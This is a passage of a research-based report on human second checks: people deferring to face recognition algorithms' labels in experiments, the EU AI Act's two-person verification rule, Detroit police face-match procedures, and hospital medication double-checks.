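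How well a viewer tells the two kinds of pair apart is a separate matter. The theory calls this ability "sensitivity", but "discrimination" avoids confusion with the share of true cases flagged. Better discrimination can reduce both kinds of error. A lower criterion only trades one for the other, since the viewer then accepts more genuine pairs and more impostors. Researchers calculate both measures from the shares of pairs accepted:

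discrimination (*d*′) = *z*(share of same-person pairs accepted) − *z*(share of different-person pairs accepted)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(share of same-person pairs accepted) + *z*(share of different-person pairs accepted)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive criterion means the viewer leans towards answering "different".

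| Label shown | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels changed the criterion but had no clear effect on discrimination, as the small differences in *d*′ could be due to chance. If labels distracted people from the faces, as other researchers had suggested, discrimination should have fallen. Howard and colleagues describe the change in criterion as a full step on the seven-point scale, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". That holds near the middle of the scale, but averaged over all answers, ratings moved by 0.39 of a step.

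The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person. They accepted more different-person pairs as matches when the label said "same" than when it said "different", by 8.7 percentage points if they thought the label came from a computer and 8.3 points if they thought it came from a person. Yet 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, while only 8% said this of computers. The influence of a first answer in this task therefore does not seem to depend on trusting computers more than people.

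Joint misses depend on how volunteers respond to a false "same" label. Those who saw one accepted 25% of the different-person pairs, while those who saw no label accepted 19%, so the false label raised the rate of missed impostors by about a third.

### When following the label would be right

The labels were right only half the time, so they contained no useful information and any shift towards them was a mistake. A reviewer should shift a lot towards the labels of an accurate algorithm. Suppose that the algorithm is right 95% of the time, that same-person and different-person pairs are equally common, and that the reviewer has a *d*′ of 1.4 and makes errors unrelated to the algorithm's. Her best criterion would then be about −2.1 after a "same" label and +2.1 after a "different" label, a gap of 4.2, compared with 0.22 in the experiment.

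This ideal reviewer would hardly ever overrule the algorithm, and she would be right 95.2% of the time, barely more often than the algorithm alone. If she also saw its similarity score and weighted it perfectly, she could reach about 96.3%, because she would know which of its answers were doubtful. So a reviewer who is much less accurate than the algorithm and sees only its verdict can add very little, but she can easily make the result worse by trusting her own judgment too much.

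People rely more on an algorithm's labels when they can see less of a face. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a digital mask over one of the two faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. The mask more than doubled the labels' influence on ratings. Without masks, reviewers wrongly accepted 21% of different-person pairs labelled "same" and 16% of those labelled "different". With masks, the figures were 33% and 13%.

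Such deference is sensible only if the algorithm remains accurate on the hard cases. In a second study, Barragan and colleagues told reviewers the algorithm's supposed accuracy, either 65% or 95%. Making them aware that it could err reduced the labels' extra influence.

### Assisted people and the algorithm alone

Carragher and colleagues used more realistic advice. They based their system's answers on a real algorithm but added a few errors for participants to catch. Among 101 participants, average accuracy rose from 76% unaided to 85% when they could see the system's answers. The system alone was right on 82 of 84 pairs (97.6%).

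Given these figures, participants must have rejected 13–15% of the system's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. They had at most two errors to catch, so catching them all could not have made up for the loss. Carragher and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which 160 people used a system that was 95% accurate. Most people improved, but average accuracy again fell short of the system's. A few participants reached 100%.

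People who trusted the system more improved more with its help. Among the 101 earlier participants, those who said they would choose a computer's help next time had improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who preferred a human partner. This does not show that trust is a good quality in a reviewer whose job is to catch the system's errors, because in a test where the system is nearly always right, someone who copied every answer would score better than almost everyone else without catching any errors.

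Some people outperform an algorithm when they can see its predictions, but not necessarily because the predictions help them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested 94 people using real predictions from an algorithm that was about 93% accurate. With the predictions, between 30 and 40 participants beat the algorithm, depending on what the researchers had told them about its reliability. However, 30 participants also beat it on a set of face pairs shown without predictions.

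Letting people choose whether to see the first answer, as second readers can in Scottish breast screening, does not seem to solve the problem. In the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people either saw the algorithm's answer with every pair or pressed a key when they wanted it. When they could choose, they asked for it on only 27% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better. They followed the advice more readily when they had requested it, but they lost the benefit of correct advice they never saw.

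### Answering first, under time pressure

Asking people to answer before they see the algorithm's result does not prevent the loss either. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated system's decision and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

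Average accuracy rose from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for final ones, still far below the system's. The system most helped people who had seen the faces for only two seconds. They switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7% of pairs, compared with 14.8% when they had ten seconds. Final accuracy was nearly the same, at 77.6% with two seconds and 79.8% with ten.

The published counts imply that participants in Hua and colleagues' study who disagreed with a correct answer from the system switched to it about half the time. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study, who also answered first, revised only about one in 20 of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were specialists who could still see the X-ray, whereas Hua and colleagues' participants were untrained and could not look at the faces again. Showing people the system's answer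 after they have committed to their own can therefore work almost like blinded verification in one setting and lead to a great deal of deference in another.

Deferring to the system also led participants to abandon correct answers. On the pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level after they saw the system's decision. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when they had called it a guess. The fall was smallest with ten seconds of viewing, but the system made only two errors in each time condition, too few to show whether time pressure makes people accept more errors.

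### When impostors are rare

In most of these experiments, half the pairs show different people, but at a real border very few travellers use someone else's passport, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people missed about a quarter of impostors when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only 10% were.

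Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 showed different people. Their algorithm got all 160 right, and they told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Participants judged each pair unaided and then again with the algorithm's result. One group of 54 saw its similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both groups improved by about the same amount, and nobody in either group matched the algorithm's perfect accuracy. But the group that saw only verdicts leaned further towards answering "same", which makes impostors easier to miss. Seeing the scores helped people decide how far to follow the algorithm, and they changed their confidence less when a score was close to the boundary between "same" and "different". People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the algorithm's score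 was decisive or marginal.

A separate group that never saw the algorithm's results was about as inclined to answer "same" as the group that saw its verdicts. The verdicts may therefore have left this tendency unchanged, while the scores reduced it.

The two groups also differed in their unaided answers, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's result for that pair. The experiments ran one after the other without random assignment, so differences between the participants could have contributed. But the lean appeared within the first 40 pairs in the group that saw verdicts, and developed more slowly in the group that saw scores. Seeing the results for earlier pairs probably changed how people judged new ones. Judges who answer first don't see the algorithm's answer to the current pair, but they can still learn from earlier pairs that it nearly always reports a match.

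### When averaging lowers accuracy

A weakness of averaging is that it gives both parties equal weight even if one is much better. If each rating equals the right value plus a random error, the two parties' errors are independent, and the weaker party's typical error is *k* times as large as the stronger one's, then averaging beats the stronger party alone only if *k* is less than √3, or about 1.73. This is because, with the stronger party's error variance set to 1, the average has an error variance of (1 + *k*²)/4, which must be below 1. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the limit drops to about 1.3.

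Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found the same pattern in real ratings. On a test of 84 pairs, they averaged the ratings of each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, with those of a 2015 algorithm. The closer a person's accuracy was to the algorithm's, the more the average improved on the better of the two. A person could be up to 0.092 AUC worse than the algorithm and still improve its accuracy, so someone with an AUC of 0.855 could help an algorithm with an AUC of 0.947. But about a quarter of the human–algorithm averages were less accurate than the algorithm alone.

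The researchers also reanalysed the 20-pair test from 2018, where the limit was 0.188. The table shows average AUCs for both tests. For the last row, the researchers used the algorithm's answers alone whenever a person scored too far below it.

| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Algorithm averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Algorithm averaged only with people near its accuracy | 0.969 | 0.975 |

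On the 20-pair test, averaging the algorithm's judgments with those of all participants, including students, gave a worse mean result than the algorithm alone. The impressive 2018 result came from averaging its judgments with those of examiners. Carragher and colleagues' 101 earlier participants also judged pairs from the 84-pair test, and were much less accurate than the system when they could see its answers. This contrast favours averaging over visible review but is only suggestive, because the studies used different people, algorithms and measures of accuracy.

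The selective rule probably looks better in this analysis than it would in use, because the researchers chose the limits using the same ratings they used to measure the benefit. An employer would have to test each person beforehand and repeat the test whenever the algorithm changed. As algorithms improve, fewer people will be close enough to the algorithm's accuracy to help on ordinary photographs. A weighted average would give the less accurate party less weight instead of excluding people altogether, but it also depends on knowing how accurate each party is.

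### Whether trained examiners would do better

Most volunteers in the experiments on visible review had no training, so the results may not apply to forensic examiners, but they are still relevant to many workplaces. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers matched faces no better than untrained people, although German passport officers did better in another study. When a law requires people to verify a machine's match, those people will not always be specialists.

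Examiners differ from lay volunteers in ways that matter for a second check. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler and colleagues (2023) gave an international forensic proficiency test to 16 examiners, 37 super-recognisers, 106 novices and 10 open-source algorithms, as well as 19 forensic laboratories that each gave a group answer. The average AUC was 0.91 for examiners, 0.88 for super-recognisers, 0.88 for algorithms and 0.76 for novices. Laboratories scored highest, at 0.97, but nobody recorded whether their members had judged the faces separately before agreeing on an answer.

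Examiners were also more cautious than super-recognisers. They answered "inconclusive" 9% of the time and never declared two different people the same with high confidence. Super-recognisers almost never answered "inconclusive", and nearly a third of their errors were confident false matches. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, similarly found that examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident end. Extreme ratings count for more when ratings are averaged, so a mistaken +3 outweighs an algorithm's −2, but a mistaken +1 does not.

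Towler and colleagues then averaged ratings in groups of two or three. Groups that mixed human experts with algorithms almost always beat all-human and all-algorithm groups, reaching AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The researchers attribute this to humans and algorithms rating similarity differently. Among photographs of different people, the pairs that looked least alike to humans tended to get higher similarity scores from the algorithms.

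That disagreement may not be typical, since the test contained only seven pairs of different people. Edakoth and colleagues' much larger search found the opposite: people were more likely to be fooled by the lookalikes that current commercial algorithms scored as most similar. If newer algorithms make more of the same errors as people, combining human and algorithm judgments will catch fewer errors than the older studies suggest.

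The examiners in the 2018 and 2023 studies never saw an algorithm's answer. The studies support averaging examiners' separate ratings with an algorithm's, but cannot show whether training would stop examiners from deferring to a wrong label or overruling a correct one. A direct test would average examiners' first answers with the algorithm's scores, then show the same examiners those scores and let them revise their answers. For casework, Towler and colleagues suggest that examiners who receive a suspected match from a database search examine it independently, then compare their conclusion with the output of a second algorithm.

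## The European Union rule that two people verify a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires at least two people to check a match from certain face recognition systems before anyone acts on it. They must check it "separately", but the Act does not require anyone to hide the system's result from them. The same wrong match can therefore sway both of them, even if they never speak to each other. The rule does not apply until December 2027, and police and border agencies may be exempt.

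### Which systems and people the rule covers

The rule is in Article 14(5), part of an article on human oversight. In the European Commission's online text, an organisation that uses such a system (the "deployer") may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must be human beings ("natural persons"), so a second algorithm does not count, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

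The rule covers remote biometric identification systems. Under the Act's definitions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, identification means comparing someone's face or other features with a database to find out who they are. Verification is a one-to-one check that someone is who they claim to be. The rule therefore doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller with her own passport photograph. Most face-matching experiments use a similar task. The rule is also limited to "remote" systems. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidance by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, these are systems that identify people without their active participation, but not a sensor at a door. The rule clearly covers a camera that searches a crowd for people on a watch list.

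The system's provider must either build the two-person check into the product or specify steps for the deployer to carry out. The software could, for example, withhold a name until two people have confirmed the match, each from their own account.

### The exception for police, borders and asylum

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore needs such a law to claim the exemption. The exemption could cover the uses where a false match does the most damage, such as by leading to an arrest or a refusal of asylum.

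An exempt agency must still meet the rest of Article 14. Its staff must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. But Article 14(5) would no longer stop it from leaving the decision to one officer who has seen the match.

### Who the two people may be

A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but cannot override its articles. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. A trained security guard who runs the cameras and a trained colleague at the next desk would therefore qualify.

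The recital adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs. A log of only names and times would not show what was on each person's screen, but providers could easily record that too, much as the English breast screening software recorded whether the first opinion was hidden.

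### What "separately" requires

Suppose the system wrongly matches a shopper's face to a watch-list photograph, and two employees check the match. The deployer could show them different amounts of information.

If the second employee sees both the match and her colleague's verdict, it is unclear whether the two have verified it separately. On a narrow reading, they have, as long as each makes a check and the system logs it under that person's name. The recital supports this reading because it calls for limiting the burden and is lenient about logging. On a stricter reading, neither may rely on the other's conclusion. This fits the wording better, because "at least two natural persons" already requires two people, and "separately" should add a further requirement. It also fits the rule's purpose, which the recital bases on the serious consequences of an incorrect match. But "separately" could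 only rule out a joint decision by two people at one screen, so a court could accept the narrow reading.

Two employees clearly meet the requirement if both see the machine's match but neither sees the other's verdict. The text requires them to verify the match separately from each other, but it does not mention hiding the machine's result from either of them. The drafters probably expected the verifiers to know that result, since one of them may be the machine's operator.

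The deployer could also show each employee the two photographs without saying that the system had matched them. Article 14(5) doesn't forbid this, but it requires people to verify and confirm "that identification", and someone might object that employees cannot confirm a match they don't know about. Reveal after commitment would resolve this objection, because each employee would record a first answer, then learn of the match and formally confirm or reject it. A confirmation should count only if it agrees with the employee's first answer. Otherwise, learning of the match could still change the outcome.

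Withholding the system's result from the employees works only if they cannot guess it. If they see photographs only when the system reports a match, they will know the result, just as FBI verifiers could tell the first examiner's decision when they received only identifications. The deployer would have to mix in pairs that the system had not matched. Adding one for every reported match would double the number of comparisons, and a deployer might call that an unnecessary burden, especially if a guard has to decide before the shopper leaves.

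### Two separate people, one wrong match

A rough calculation shows how much these choices could matter. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, untrained volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of pairs showing different people when the pairs had no label, and 25% when they were labeled as the same person. Suppose two such people check 1,000 false matches, all equally hard. If neither knows of the match, both wrongly accept about 36 of them (0.19 × 0.19 × 1,000). If both see the match but not each other's verdict, they both accept about 63 (0.25 × 0.25 × 1,000). If the second person also copies the first one's verdict half the time, they both accept about 156.

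| What the two people see | Does Article 14(5) permit it? | Joint misses per 1,000 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| The match, and the second also sees the first verdict | Unclear, probably not | 156 |
| The match, but not each other's verdict | Yes | 63 |
| Only the photographs until each has answered | Yes, if both then confirm the match | 36 |

Keeping the two people apart removes the largest source of joint misses in this example, but there are still about 70% more joint misses than if neither person knew of the match. The copying rate is an assumption, and trained staff might respond to a label differently than the volunteers did. Staff may also defer more to an accurate system than the volunteers did to labels that were often wrong. All three figures would be higher if some lookalikes were harder to tell apart than others.

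Requiring two confirmations also blocks some genuine matches. The same volunteers accepted 72% of same-person pairs that were correctly labelled as the same person, so two of them would both confirm only about 52%. The rule's demand for competence and training is therefore important for confirming genuine matches as well as catching false ones.

Article 14(5) does not specify what happens when one person confirms a match and the other rejects it. It requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so a deployer could ask a third and act if that person confirms the match. With these volunteers, asking a third person would raise the share of genuine matches confirmed from 52% to 81%, but it would also raise the number of false matches confirmed from 63 to 156 per 1,000, the same number as in the copying example. A deployer who kept asking people until two confirmed the match would accept even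 more false matches.

### What guidance and standards settle

No official guidance yet settles what "separately" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems fall under the strict rules, but leave compliance with those rules to later guidelines. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Technical standards could specify what the second person may see, but they are late.

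Researchers have focused on a different part of Article 14, the requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this will be hard to enforce, because proving bias often requires knowing what the overseer would have decided without it. It recommends that future standards refer to the latest research on how people use AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds it hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own bias.

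Separation is easier to inspect because an auditor can open the software and see whether it shows the second person the first verdict, or shows the machine's result before either person answers. A standard that set rules for what the software displays would not require proof of what a reviewer was thinking.

### When the rule applies

The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14(5).

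Many systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already on the market by 2 December 2027, the rule will generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. This covers a whole model line, so a company could buy another unit of an unchanged model in 2029 without having to introduce the two-person check. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, although police and border agencies could still use the exception.

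### Detroit's rules after the Robert Williams case

Detroit's police rules for face matches require more reviewers than the EU rule does, but do not require them to work separately. The current rules come from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested. *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that software had wrongly linked his driving licence photograph to a 2018 shop theft. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its procedures.

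A second check failed to stop the error in Williams's case, according to the *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented him. Police put the photograph that the software had found into a lineup and showed it to a witness. A witness may then pick out an innocent man because of the same resemblance that caused the software's false match. Hiding the software's result from the witness would not prevent this mistake.

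The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the settlement and the new police directives. An examiner in the department's Crime Intelligence Unit searches a database of photographs for possible matches. If she finds a lead, she must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign off. The directive does not tell the second examiner to compare the photographs before learning which one the first examiner chose. The standard form puts the image from the crime, the photograph of the suspect and the spaces for all three names on one page. The procedure therefore allows both the second examiner and the supervisor to see the first examiner's choice when they review it.

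Detroit police nevertheless said an earlier version of this policy, adopted after Williams's arrest, had "three independent sign offs", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Metro Times reports that police arrested other people on faulty matches even under the newer policies that preceded the settlement. Its report does not show whether the reviewers in those cases saw one another's conclusions, so it is unclear from the report whether blinding would have helped.

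Detroit's directive on lineups is much stricter about blinding. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that the police used face recognition. The lineup may not include the image that the search produced, and the witness must record how confident she is. These rules protect witnesses from suggestion by the police, but Detroit does not give its own examiners similar protection.

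The strongest safeguard against a false match is requiring other evidence. Before holding a photo lineup, police need reliable evidence, beyond a face match, that links the suspect to the crime. They cannot arrest someone based only on a match and a lineup identification. They also need evidence, such as DNA or phone records, that is unlikely to be wrong merely because two people look alike. Two senior officers must also approve the arrest or warrant request. Article 14(5) requires confirmation of the match but no evidence beyond the face.

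Detroit also gives later reviewers information that could help them reject a lead. The examiner's report must list any edits to the image and any features, such as poor lighting, that make it less reliable. It must also state how many other photographs of the suspect are in the database. If there are five others and the search returned none of them, the match deserves more suspicion.

A federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. The police must report each week how many searches they ran and how many produced leads, but the directive does not require them to report how often the second examiner rejected a lead.

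## Double-checking of medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require that before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse check them without hearing the first nurse's answer. This rule is clearer than the EU's requirement that two people verify a match "separately". In practice, though, nurses usually make primed checks, a form of visible review in which the second nurse already has the first nurse's information. In a Sydney children's hospital, primed checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Nurses there made too few independent checks for researchers to tell whether those worked better.

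### How an independent double-check should work

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organisation, recommends independent double-checks for a small number of high-risk medicines and tasks. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* gives the example of a chemotherapy syringe. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, fills the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order herself and compares her result with the syringe. If she reads the syringe before doing her own calculation, she sees the pharmacist's answer and is no longer blinded.

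Using ISMP's checklist, the second person first checks whether the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the prescriber's order. They then consider whether the order itself makes sense, for example whether the dose suits the patient's weight and whether the patient is allergic to the drug. For an infusion, they also check the pump settings and where the line is attached.

In a primed check, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" To see why ISMP objects to this, suppose a child weighs 10 kg and is prescribed 10 mg of ibuprofen per kilogram. The liquid contains 20 mg per millilitre, so the right amount is 5 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 16 kg, draws up 8 ml and tells her colleague, "Ibuprofen, 8 ml." The colleague agrees because the drug and the amount in the syringe match what she was told, but the dose is 60% too high.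 If she had calculated the dose from the chart, she would have got 5 ml and noticed the difference.

According to ISMP, independent checks are good at catching random mistakes because a second person rarely makes the same one. They are less good at catching errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, which can mislead both people even when they work separately.

ISMP writes that independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But the two studies behind the 95% figure tested pharmacy work, not nurses at the bedside. ISMP also lists studies with lower detection rates. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 33% of the nurse pairs assigned to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned to single-check. In another simulation, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary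 checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Besides not seeing the first answer, a second nurse may therefore need precise instructions about what to check.

### What observers saw in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied double-checks made during actual patient care. In 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards and recorded 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children. A reviewer compared these records with the children's charts without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for mistakes in timing.

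The observers classed a check as independent only if the nurses did every visible step separately, from comparing the medicine with the chart to checking the amount in the syringe. A check counted as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step, and as incomplete if the nurses left out a step.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
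| Independent double-check | 36 | 7 |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 409 |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 | 1,161 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with double-check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without | 71 | 37 |

Nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses that required it, but only 1% independently. The error rates with and without a double-check were almost identical. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Primed checks may therefore have a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect. The comparison group had only 231 doses, and some of those had an incomplete check from a second nurse.

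The optional checks had a better result. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming does not seem to make a second check worthless. Nurses may have paid more attention to a check they had asked for, especially as those with under two years' experience asked most often. But nurses also double-checked more when they were not multitasking, and calmer conditions could have reduced errors on their own. The analysis adjusted for multitasking, but perhaps not for everything else that made conditions calmer.

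### Why 36 independent checks prove little

About 40% of the doses that required a double-check contained at least one error, most of them minor. Among 36 such doses, we would expect about 15 with an error, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 9 to 20. If independent checks had prevented a quarter of the faulty doses, the expected number would have fallen only to about 11, well within that range. The nurses who made those 36 checks may also have been unusually careful. Westbrook and colleagues analysed the independent and primed checks together instead of comparing them, and wrote that the value of independence "remains unanswered".

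*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of which reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. It concluded that there is too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. Both positions fit the evidence, because a study of primed checks cannot show that independent ones fail.

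### A trial that enforced independence

A more recent simulation experiment, described in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), avoided the problem by making nurses check independently. In pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines that contained deliberate errors. Each pair did some of the work with single checks and some with independent double-checks, in random order.

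| | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checks caught more errors overall, but only experienced nurses clearly benefited. Newer nurses appeared to catch fewer errors with independent checks, though this could be due to chance. The overall gain was smaller than it would have been if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. A nurse working alone missed about 34% of the errors, so a pair would then have missed about 11%, but the pairs missed 22%.

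Some errors were probably hard for any nurse to detect, which would raise the number that both nurses missed even if they had no contact. The researchers also found signs of "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. Newer nurses detected 26% more errors when working alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Hiding the first nurse's answer from the second does not prevent this, because the first nurse still knows that a colleague will check her work.

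Westbrook argues from this and other evidence that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks. She writes that nurses in the simulation were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe individual nurses' performance, since the pairs together detected more errors than nurses working alone. Her practical objections are stronger, because an independent double-check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines and most nurses said they could not do such checks on a busy ward. The trial had no primed checks, so it cannot separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of having a second nurse.

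### How a signature replaces a check

For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a paediatric pharmacist spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England. Policy there required independent checks of most medicines, but one nurse said colleagues would show her a bottle and say, "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", leaving her to answer yes or no. Both nurses then signed, so a manager auditing the signatures would find that staff had followed the rule.

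The nurses worked this way because they were short of colleagues and time, and people constantly interrupted them. The rooms for preparing medicines were also cramped. In one, a computer trolley stood where a second nurse would have worked. Familiarity also made the full procedure seem pointless. One nurse, who had given a child the same dose for three shifts, reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The prescription may still be right, but a nurse can draw up the wrong amount of a familiar drug.

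The rules sometimes seemed arbitrary to staff. One nurse could give a salbutamol inhaler after a single check, but needed a second nurse if she attached a spacer, the plastic chamber that helps a child inhale the drug. A nurse responsible for medication safety asked whether the children's service would drop the two-nurse rule for oral medicines, but it refused.

Unclear policies may contribute. In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 63% stated that the check must be independent. But only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. One medication safety officer told the researchers that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

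Better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The Sydney hospital's policy explained at length that nurses must not prime each other and included a flow chart of their roles, yet 99% of required checks were still not independent. Many staff also prefer to check together. In a 2016 study cited by ISMP, three-quarters of practitioners did, and only a quarter considered independence essential.

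A shared check can reassure nurses whether or not it catches errors. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. About 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared, although 28% said double-checks were often a superficial routine. Only 15% admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said this of colleagues. Like the pathologists in Elmore's trial, the nurses may underestimate their own tendency to defer.

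### The case for fewer checks

ISMP recommends that hospitals do fewer double-checks and do them properly. It does not advise them for every high-risk drug or for every child, whereas 78% of the English policies required them for all children's medicines. It prefers that hospitals use barcode scanners to confirm the patient and drug, and save independent checks for risks a scanner cannot detect, such as a wrongly programmed pump. Hospitals may also be repeating the wrong checks. In one of ISMP's examples, several people and a computer all calculate a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle.

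Double-checking medicines takes up skilled people's time, as a second examination does in forensic laboratories. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that required checks across the Sydney hospital took 133 hours of second nurses' time each day, at an average of 6.4 minutes per check. Drugs given into a vein made up 29% of the doses that needed a check, and each of these checks took 7.9 minutes. Limiting the rule to those drugs would cut the daily total to about 48 hours, leaving the second nurse more time to work out each dose from the chart.

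One American children's intensive care unit went further and allowed single checks of high-risk medicines. Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (2024) summarises a review of nearly 38,000 doses over 40 months, which found that double-checks made no difference to the number of medication incidents staff reported. However, a second check is one way for staff to notice errors, so removing it could reduce reports even if more errors reached patients. Deaths and length of stay did not rise either, but most medication errors are too minor to affect those measures.

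Another way to use fewer checkers is to choose them carefully. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, interviewed 26 nurses at a Hong Kong emergency department that assigns trained senior nurses to check high-risk drugs. The team's earlier research had linked these checkers to better compliance with the full independent procedure, which fits the simulation's finding that experienced nurses benefit most. However, the interviewees said designated checkers were often hard to find at night.

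### An Italian survey that points the other way

A survey of Italian neonatal units seems to support checking everything. *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 89 of the 117 units contacted. The units estimated how many medication errors they had in 2020 and described how they checked drug preparation. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

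| Who checks the preparation of drugs | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| A second nurse checks all drugs | 30 | 27% |
| A second person checks only high-risk drugs | 35 | 69% |
| Nobody | 24 | 38% |

The odds of reporting at least five errors were six times as high in units that checked only high-risk drugs as in units that checked everything. But units that checked nothing also reported fewer errors than units with selective checks, and their odds did not differ significantly from those of units that checked everything. Checking some drugs seems unlikely to cause more errors than checking none, so it is more likely that units with selective checks were better at noticing and reporting errors.

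Other answers support this explanation. Units with electronic or anonymous reporting systems were more likely to report five or more errors, as were units in northern Italy. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so they could not tell whether better reporting explained the result for selective checks. Massenzi and colleagues suggest in one passage that selective checks detect more errors and in another that the data support more thorough checking.

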